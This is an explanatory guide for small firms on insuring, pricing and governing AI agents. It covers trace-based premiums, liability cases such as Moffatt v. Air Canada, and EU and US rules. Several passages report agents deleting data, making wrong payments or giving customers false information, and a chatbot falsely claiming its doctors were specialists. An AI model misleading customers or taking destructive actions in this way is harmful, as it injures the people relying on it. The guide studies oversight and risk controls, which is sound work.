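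**Armilla** issues policies on behalf of insurers at Lloyd's of London. The policies have limits of up to $25 million and cover claims over an agent's wrong decisions, improper use of tools or failure to pass a problem to a person (Armilla AI, 2026). They also cover defence costs and insurable fines under AI regulations. Armilla's customers range from growing AI companies to members of the Fortune 1000. The example firm, with $2 million in revenue, has little use for a $25 million limit, but the company that supplies its agent might need one.

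The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) combines insurance with a standard called AIUC-1. Fortune (2025) describes audits in which testers try to make an agent fail, leak data or act dangerously. The policies cover both the companies that sell agents and their customers, and safer agents cost less to insure. A full audit makes more sense for a vendor with thousands of customers than for one wholesaler. A small firm can ask its vendor whether it has an AIUC-1 certificate, what its insurance covers and whether a customer can claim on it. The certificate covers the agent the auditors tested, not the logins and instructions the firm later gives it.

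Two other products are less suited to the example firm. Corgi (2026) adds AI cover to errors and omissions policies for technology companies. Testudo covers firms that use other companies' generative AI, and Big I reports that Testudo doesn't ask for an invasive audit. That saves the customer time, but the insurer learns less about how carefully the customer supervises its agents.

### Pricing a job from the agent's log

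Insurers have hardly any past claims involving agents to set premiums from. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes setting the premium for each job from the agent's trace, the log of every tool it used. The premium would also depend on the customer and the kind of task, because the same command can be harmless in a test copy of a payment system and very expensive in the live one.

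The method scores each action for irreversibility, from 0 for reading a file to 1 for a permanent deletion. A deletion scores 0.7 if the data can be restored, an email scores 0.8, and a completed payment scores 0.9. The method then multiplies this score by a weighted sum based on how much the action affects, how uncertain the agent is, when in the job the action happens, and how clearly the log would show that the agent caused the loss. An action that changes nothing therefore adds no risk, however uncertain the agent is.

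The combined scores give a probability of loss. The customer's assets, the deductible and the limit turn that probability into an expected claim, and the premium is:

*premium = (1 + θ) × expected claim + λ × CVaR of the claim*

Here *θ* is a margin on the expected claim, and *λ* is the charge for each dollar of average loss in the worst 5% of cases. The insurer needs this charge because it must have money available for bad years.

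In one worked example, a coding agent corrects how a program reads dates and then rewrites records in a live database. Six of its ten actions only read files. The rewrite, which the agent runs without a rehearsal, raises the estimated probability of loss from 6% to 23%, and the final estimate is 22%. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453. Adding $50 for administration gives:

*premium = 1.05 × $6,453 + 0.3 × $18,327 + $50 = $12,324*

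The CVaR of $18,327 seems too low. If there is a 22% chance of losing $29,200, every case in the worst 5% is a loss of that amount, so the CVaR should be $29,200 and the premium about $15,600. Either premium is far more than the $80 that Xu and colleagues assume an engineer's review of such a job costs, so it would make more sense to have someone review the rewrite before it runs.

Their rule for intervening compares exactly these amounts:

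*intervene if the expected claim prevented ≥ the extra cost of intervening*

This is the earlier rule for the value of a check, but software applies it while the agent is working. In the database example, the alarm would sound at the rewrite, before any record changed.

Xu and colleagues tested several policies on 1,000 real logs of coding agents, to which they attached invented customers and losses. More accurate premiums left the CVaR exactly where it was, because charging the right price for a deletion doesn't stop the deletion. Intervening did reduce it:

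| Policy | Jobs sent for intervention | CVaR per job |
|---|---|---|
| Premiums only | 0% | About $11,000 |
| Stop at every deletion, database or payment action | 25.7% | $5,018 |
| Follow a panel of AI models | 51.3% | About $3,100 |
| Intervene where the expected saving exceeds the cost | 18.8% | $3,069 |

The last policy cut the CVaR by 72%. It gave the same protection as the panel with just over a third of the reviews, and did better than stopping at every dangerous kind of action. For a small firm, this supports checking expensive and irreversible actions rather than every action that uses a powerful tool.

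The dollar figures are much less certain than the ranking. Xu and colleagues based the size of the losses on scenarios guided by public incidents, not on insurance claims. They assumed that a failed financial job costs $501,000 on average and a failed coding job $24,300. Experts accepted 295 of 300 sampled labels unchanged, which suggests that the rules are reasonable but doesn't confirm the amounts. Xu and colleagues also assumed how much loss an intervention prevents. If reviewers were as inattentive as the testers in Anthropic's study, the reduction would be far smaller than 72%.

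The risk score is also only a modest predictor of which coding jobs will fail. It reached 0.637 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. A machine-learning model did slightly better, at 0.676, but Xu and colleagues prefer the risk score because a customer or claims adjuster can see why a job received its score.

Some argue that an insurer can price an agent only if it does a fixed kind of task with limited permissions, because otherwise the insurer can't predict its future jobs well enough from its past ones. Limiting an agent's credentials may therefore help a firm get insurance as well as prevent losses. An agent with all of the office's passwords might be impossible to insure at a sensible price.

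### Moral hazard, adverse selection and shared failures

**Moral hazard** means that people take less care when somebody else pays for part of the loss. The example firm's weekly review costs $375 a year and prevents $696 of expected loss. If the firm also bought the policy described above, its share of the remaining class C loss would fall from $1,160 to $580 a year. The review would then save the owner only $348, less than it costs. An owner who followed the basic rule would stop reviewing the payments, and the number of serious mistakes would rise.

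Deductibles limit this problem by leaving part of every loss with the firm. Coinsurance, under which the firm pays a fixed share such as 20%, does the same for larger losses. An insurer can also make the review a condition of cover.

Xu and colleagues suggest that customers should have to disclose an agent's tasks, independence and transaction limits, and that insurers should reassess the risk after a major model upgrade. Reassessment could be awkward for a small firm, because its supplier may change the model without telling the firm.

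**Adverse selection** arises when the insurer can't tell risky customers from safe ones. On the example firm's figures, the imagined policy would pay out an average of $4,000 a year to a firm without limits and $580 to one with backups. If customers were split evenly between the two, the insurer would have to charge at least $2,290. An owner with backups who can borrow would value the policy at only about $880, and so would leave. Only the risky firms would remain, and the premium would rise to at least $4,000.

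In simulations by Xu and colleagues where every customer paid the same premium, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per job and left, while customers with financial agents received a subsidy of up to $55,000. Asking about backups and permissions allows an insurer to charge a careful firm less, though the questions may annoy an owner applying for cover.

**Shared failures** are harder for an insurer to manage. House fires in different towns rarely happen together, so an insurer with many customers can predict its yearly claims. But a few providers supply the models behind most agents, so a faulty update to one model could cause mistakes at thousands of firms in the same week.

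Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers who each pay $1,000 a year. In an ordinary year, claims average $500 per customer. Each year there is a 1% chance of a bad update, which would lead one customer in ten to claim $200,000 and raise the average to $20,000. The premium is higher than the long-run average claim of $695, but in a bad year the insurer would owe $200 million after collecting $10 million in premiums.

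Adding customers doesn't help. Xu and colleagues prove that, as the number of customers grows, the variance of the average claim approaches:

*q × (1 − q) × (bad-year average − ordinary average)²*

Here *q* is the chance of a shared failure. In this example, the standard deviation stays at about $1,940 per customer, however many customers the insurer has. The insurer has to hold more capital, buy its own insurance from a reinsurer, or limit what it pays for shared failures.

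In the simulations by Xu and colleagues, charging more for the worst years made premiums more likely to cover claims and expenses, but it drove buyers away. Premiums were sufficient in only 23.8% of trials when *λ* was 0.3, and in 79.8% when it was 1. The simulated insurer had no outside capital or reinsurance, so the trials overstate how often a real one would fail. An owner should still check the insurer's financial strength rating, and ask whether the policy has a sublimit or exclusion for failures that affect many customers at once.

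### When a policy is worth buying

Like the merchant's cover for the ship, a policy usually fails the basic rule but can still be worth buying. The test is:

*buy if premium < expected payout + value to the owner of the reduced risk*

The table applies this to the imagined policy with the $10,000 deductible. The estimates of the right-hand side use the same logarithmic utility and the same two owners as before, one who can borrow and one who can't but has $100,000 safe from creditors. The first premium assumes the insurer pays out 60 cents of each premium dollar, and the second uses the formula from Xu and colleagues.

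| Per year | Before limits | After limits and weekly review |
|---|---|---|
| Expected payout | $4,000 | $232 |
| Premium if the insurer pays out 60% | $6,670 | $390 |
| Premium from the formula | $28,250 | $1,690 |
| Most worth paying if the owner can borrow | $6,900 | $350 |
| Most worth paying if the owner can't borrow | $29,200 | $1,270 |

The formula gives such high premiums because the CVaR of a claim this rare is 20 times the expected payout, so at a *λ* of 0.3 the tail charge alone is six times the expected payout. Xu and colleagues designed the formula for single jobs, and an insurer with many largely independent customers should be able to charge less.

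Before the firm sets any limits, the cheaper policy is barely worth its price to an owner who can borrow, but well worth it to one who can't. But $2,000 spent on backups and narrow credentials is worth about $10,000 a year to the owner who can borrow, so it makes sense to pay for those before considering insurance.

Once the firm has limits and review in place, the policy is worth little. To an owner who can borrow, it is worth slightly less than a $390 premium, and few insurers are likely to assess an agent and issue a policy for that amount. If the smallest premium on offer were $1,500, the policy wouldn't be worth buying even for an owner who couldn't borrow.

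That conclusion depends on the backups working. If restoration succeeded only half the time, the policy would be worth about $6,000 to an owner who couldn't borrow, but a premium based on a 60% payout would be about $1,400. The owner should then buy the policy, or at least test the backups. Testing costs about $640 a year in staff time.

Backups don't protect the firm against **claims by others**. Restoring a database doesn't help a customer who was hurt by following an agent's wrong safety instruction. Suppose the firm has a 0.1% chance each year of facing a $1,000,000 claim, which would close it. The owner with $100,000 safe from creditors would pay up to about $1,720 a year for full cover. If the insurer pays out 60% of premiums in claims, the premium would be about $1,670, so the policy is just worth buying. It is worth more if it also covers legal fees, since even a claim that fails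 can cost tens of thousands of dollars to defend.

The firm's general liability and errors and omissions policies may already cover an agent's mistakes if they contain no AI exclusion, and paying for the same cover twice would waste money. If the insurer adds an exclusion at renewal, the owner can compare the cost of a separate AI policy with the cost of switching to an insurer without one.

A **customer's contract** can be reason enough to buy insurance, since some customers may refuse to buy from a firm that uses agents unless its liability policy covers the agents' mistakes. The example firm keeps 60 cents of each dollar of sales, so a $3,000 premium pays for itself if it saves more than $5,000 of yearly sales. A customer who buys $80,000 a year is worth $48,000, which would justify the premium even if the firm never made a claim. Before signing, the owner should check that the policy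 meets the contract's required limit and has no AI exclusion that removes the cover the customer asked for.

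## Legal duties and paperwork

The law requires some oversight even when it doesn't pay for itself, but an owner can stop using the agent for a job that triggers a legal duty. The owner should therefore subtract the cost of compliance when working out what the agent is worth on that job. If an agent saves $3,000 a year on a job but the law requires $5,000 of extra work before the firm may use it, the firm should do the job another way.

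Other paperwork is voluntary, so the owner can weigh it like any other control. Its value depends partly on who has to pay when an agent causes harm.

### Who answers for an agent's acts

The best-known ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the reply linked to a page that contradicted it. Moffatt bought two full-price flights and applied within the 90 days, and the airline refused the refund.

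Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. It found that the airline owed its customer, Moffatt, a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the website against another. The airline had to pay C$812.02, which included C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

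The award is small because it covers one customer. If a chatbot gave the same wrong answer to 300 people who each lost as much, the damages would total about C$195,000.

This small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts. Air Canada also defended itself poorly, telling the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked and relying on contract terms it never produced. A firm that could show how it tested its agent might do better, since the tribunal asked whether the airline had been careful.

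DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that courts may in effect be holding companies strictly liable for what their chatbots say. It describes a case in Hamm, Germany, where a cosmetic medical practice's chatbot falsely called its two doctors specialists in aesthetic medicine. The court rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party and banned the claims. It held the doctors responsible as managing directors, so a limited company may not always shield the people who run it. The court allowed an appeal.

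Both cases concern statements, but the most important recent ruling on an agent's actions is the Ninth Circuit's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026). Perplexity's AI assistant carried out tasks on Amazon's website through customers' own accounts. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an American anti-hacking law, and won a preliminary injunction. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the appeals court lifted the injunction on August 4 and sent the case back. The judges reasoned that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers with the agent's help.

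By the same reasoning, if the example firm's agent logs in to a supplier's website, the firm is probably the one accessing it, not the company that made the agent. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) notes that website owners can still bring contract and tort claims, and advises retailers to prohibit automated agents in their terms of use. A firm whose agent buys stock online should check each site's terms, or it could lose its account.

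The ruling doesn't settle who pays when an agent deletes a customer's records or sends money to the wrong supplier. Lawyers quoted in Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026) consider the agent's developer the most obvious target, but say victims may also be able to sue the firm that deployed it. The anti-hacking law also requires intent, and no court has decided how to judge intent when an AI system causes an intrusion on its own.

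A 2025 California law, AB 316, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". DLA Piper notes that they can still dispute what caused the harm, whether anyone could have foreseen it and how much of the fault belongs to others. A firm needs records to make any of these arguments.

### What the supplier will pay

A firm that has compensated a customer may want the money back from its AI supplier. *Who Pays When Your AI Agent Signs the Wrong Check?* (Goryachev, 2026) cites an insurance industry report which found that standard supplier contracts cap damages at 12 months of fees. OpenAI's December 2024 terms for individual users capped damages at $100 or what the user had paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever was greater.

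If the example firm pays $200 a month for its agent, such a cap would limit its claim to $2,400, or 0.6% of a $400,000 loss. The firm would also have to show that the supplier was at fault, which could easily cost more than $2,400 in legal fees, so it is safer to plan on recovering nothing from the supplier.

Without these caps, a supplier would have to charge far more. Before the example firm sets any limits, its expected loss in class C is $8,000 a year, more than three times the $2,400 fee. The supplier also couldn't stop a customer from increasing that risk by giving the agent a powerful login.

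Large buyers now demand kill switches, audit trails and advance notice of model changes, according to Goryachev. A 12-person firm usually can't negotiate these terms, but it can choose a supplier that offers them to every customer. Notice of model changes is particularly useful because the owner then knows when the agent's past record has become less reliable.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act can apply to a firm outside the EU if people in the EU use its AI system's output, as Gardhouse and colleagues explain. The Act has no separate category for agents, but the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* confirms that agents fall under the rules for AI systems. A firm's duties depend mainly on what it uses the agent for and whether it built the agent.

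The dates changed in July 2026 with the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026):

| Duty | Who must comply | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Support staff in learning about AI | Every firm that provides or uses AI at work | February 2, 2025; softened July 27, 2026 |
| Design AI so that people know they are dealing with it | The system's provider | August 2, 2026 |
| Label deepfakes and some published text | The firm using the AI | August 2, 2026 |
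| Rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring | Provider and user, with different duties | December 2, 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products | Provider and user, with different duties | August 2, 2028 |

The first duty is light, since a firm must take measures to help its staff understand AI but does not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. For the example firm, an hour's training for the three or four people who work with the agent might be enough.

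The second duty falls on the provider, usually the supplier. A firm that commissions its own customer-service agent could also become the provider, because the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under their own name. The firm can comply by having the agent identify itself as AI at the start of each conversation. The duty does not cover an agent that only files invoices in the background.

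Many agents in small firms face few legal requirements beyond this. The European Commission (2025) cites an estimate, made when it was drafting the Act, that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements. That estimate predates today's agents, so it may not describe them well.

High-risk uses are much more demanding. The law firm Arthur Cox lists the main areas, which include employment, education, biometrics and access to essential services. Orders, refunds and supplier payments would not normally be among them, but ranking job applicants would. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out what a firm that uses such a system must do:

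- follow the provider's instructions
- assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it
- monitor the system, suspend it if it seems to present a serious risk, and report serious incidents
- keep the logs it controls for at least six months
- tell workers before using the system on them, and tell people when it helps make decisions about them

A firm must also be able to prove that it did these things. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that an organisation chart is not an oversight control. A regulator would want to see the reviewer's name, what that person may decide, what triggers an intervention and what happened when the system behaved abnormally. Even with all this in place, a competent reviewer may miss most mistakes. Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that the EU AI Act's oversight rules suit agents poorly because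 agents are meant to work largely without people.

A company that builds its own agent takes on further duties. CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026) gives an example from recruitment. If a recruiter uses Microsoft's Copilot to summarise CVs and then judges the candidates personally, the company has the lighter duties of a user. If the recruiting team uses Copilot Studio to build an agent that scores and shortlists candidates, the company may become the provider of a high-risk system, even if it doesn't control the underlying model. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that the model's provider and the agent's provider can be different companies with different obligations.

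Suppose the example firm receives 100 job applications a year. Spending 10 minutes reading each one would take about 17 hours and cost $667. If complying with the rules for users took 60 hours a year, it would cost $2,400. A firm this size should probably keep its agent out of hiring.

The Act's relief for small firms mostly helps those that build AI. The July amendment lets all small and medium-sized providers of high-risk systems use a simplified quality management system, previously open only to the very smallest. It also gives them priority access to the EU-level test programmes run by the AI Office. Article 26, which sets out the duties of firms that use high-risk systems, has no exemption by size.

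Small firms face lower fines. Fines for breaking the transparency rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is the lower of the two, which is $60,000 for the example firm. Authorities must also consider a small firm's economic viability. A $60,000 fine would still take 40% of the example firm's yearly profit.

A high-risk system on the market before its deadline comes under the new rules only if its design changes significantly. Relying on this exemption for long is risky, since a supplier that replaces the agent's model may well change the design enough to end it.

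### The Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and makes clear that software, including AI, is a product. A person harmed by a defective product can claim from its manufacturer without proving carelessness. The manufacturer can't exclude that liability by contract, so a cap of 12 months' fees would not limit an injured person's claim.

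The directive does much less for firms that use agents. Only individuals can claim, and only for injury, damage to property or loss of data. It excludes property used exclusively for work and data used for professional purposes. If a defective agent erased the example firm's order records, the firm would still depend on its contract with the supplier. If the firm sold software under its own name, or substantially modified someone else's product, it could itself be liable as the manufacturer.

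### State laws with size thresholds

Some American states exempt small firms or ask less of them. The California Consumer Privacy Act covers businesses with annual revenue above about $26.6 million, adjusted for inflation. It also covers smaller businesses that buy, sell or share the personal data of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or that earn at least half their revenue from selling or sharing such data. From January 1, 2027, covered firms that let automated systems make significant decisions about people, such as whom to hire, must follow new rules on notice and opting out. The example firm is well below the revenue threshold. California's AB 316 has no size threshold, so the firm couldn't use its agent's autonomy as a defense there.

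Under a 2025 Texas law, SB 2610, a business with fewer than 250 employees avoids punitive damages after a data breach if it had a suitable cybersecurity programme. Simplified measures such as password rules and staff training are enough for a business with fewer than 20 employees, but one with 100 or more must follow a recognised security framework to qualify. Victims can still claim their actual losses. The protection probably wouldn't apply if an agent accidentally deleted data, because nobody would have stolen any.

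### What governance work costs

The hours and prices in this table are assumptions for the example firm, with staff time at $40 an hour.

| Governance work (assumptions) | First year | Each later year | Main benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory of agents, logins and permissions | 6 hours, $240 | 3 hours, $120 | Fewer losses |
| Person in charge, with a stand-in | 12 hours, $480 | 12 hours, $480 | Smaller losses |
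| Action log, read every two weeks | 20 hours, $800 | 13 hours, $520 | Smaller losses; evidence in a dispute |
| Incident plan | 8 hours, $320 | 4 hours, $160 | Smaller losses |
| Written policy | 4 hours, $160 | 2 hours, $80 | Evidence in a dispute |
| Total for the firm's own work | 50 hours, $2,000 | 34 hours, $1,360 | |
| Outside audit | $10,000 | $10,000 | Satisfying customers |
| Certification | $10,000 | $10,000 | Satisfying customers |

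With limits and the weekly review in place, the example firm's remaining expected loss is about $9,160 a year. The firm's own governance work pays for itself in later years if it reduces that loss by 15%, which seems achievable.

The **inventory** reveals powerful logins that nobody remembers, like the token in the PocketOS case. Narrowing the agent's permissions also starts with a list of every account it can reach, so an owner who has already made that list has done most of the inventory.

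Reading the action log limits losses from mistakes that build up. In the earlier example, a wrong discount costs $400 a day. Finding it after 10 working days instead of 21 saves $4,400, so spending $520 a year on reading the log pays for itself if such a mistake happens more than about once every eight years. If a customer complains, the log also shows what the agent did.

The **incident plan** can be a single page covering how to cut off the agent's access, whom to call at each provider and where the backups are. At PocketOS, reaching somebody who could help took far longer than restoring the data. The plan costs the example firm $160 a year, which would be worthwhile if it saved one day's lost sales ($4,800) just once in 30 years. The **person in charge** and their stand-in must both be able to stop the agent without asking the owner first.

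A written policy prevents few mistakes by itself, but it can help the firm show that it took care. The National Law Review advises companies to treat their safeguard protocols and testing procedures as future court exhibits, because jurors will want to see what a company did before the incident. But a policy that promises a daily review is damaging evidence if the log shows that nobody looked for three months, so a small firm should promise only what it will do.

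An **outside audit** and **certification** are much harder to justify as ways to reduce losses. Together they cost $20,000 a year in this example, more than twice the firm's remaining expected loss, so they would fail the basic rule even if they prevented every mistake. They make sense if customers insist on them, but at a margin of 60 cents per dollar of sales, they would have to win or keep at least $33,300 in yearly sales to cover their cost. The owner should first ask whether the customer would accept the supplier's certificate, for example under AIUC-1, along with the firm's own policy and log.

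The same $20,000 weighs very differently on a larger business. The table compares the example firm with one fifty times its size in every respect:

| | Example firm | Firm fifty times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly profit | $150,000 | $7,500,000 |
| $20,000 as a share of profit | 13.3% | 0.27% |
| Remaining expected loss per year | $9,160 | $458,000 |
| Cut in that loss needed to justify $20,000 | Impossible | 4.4% |

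The larger firm's audit would probably cost more, because the firm has more agents to examine. Even if it cost five times as much, it would take only 1.3% of the firm's profit.

### Should small firms be exempt?

Supporters of exemptions base their case on this difference. If the law required the $20,000 audit and certification, fifty firms like the example firm would together pay $1 million, while one firm of their combined size might pay $20,000. Some of the fifty would stop using agents that do little harm. *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026), from the technology trade association ACT, says the group's members considered the AI Act's high-risk duties disproportionate for small companies. EU lawmakers accepted part of this argument when they softened the training duty, citing the burden on smaller enterprises.

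However, a customer who follows an agent's wrong safety instructions is hurt just as badly when the firm has only 12 employees. Together, the fifty small firms' agents take as many actions as the large firm's, so exempting the small firms could leave just as many people unprotected.

Small firms may need rules more than large ones, because their owners have too little reason to prevent harm that the firm couldn't pay for. In the earlier example of wrong safety instructions, a $20,000 audit that cut the risk by three-quarters would prevent $30,000 of expected harm a year but save the owner only $10,800.

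Size thresholds also create a problem for growing firms, since hiring one more person can bring a set of new duties. Partly for this reason, the EU's July amendment extends several kinds of relief to companies that have just outgrown the small and medium-sized category.

A better rule would depend mainly on what the agent can do. Invoice-filing mistakes cost the example firm $3,800 a year, so a $20,000 audit could not be worthwhile for an agent that only files invoices. An agent that gives safety advice could justify such an audit even at a two-person firm. Small size is still a good reason to simplify a firm's paperwork, as Texas does, and to lower its fines, but it is a much weaker reason to excuse the firm from cheap precautions such as narrow permissions, a log and a person who can stop the agent.
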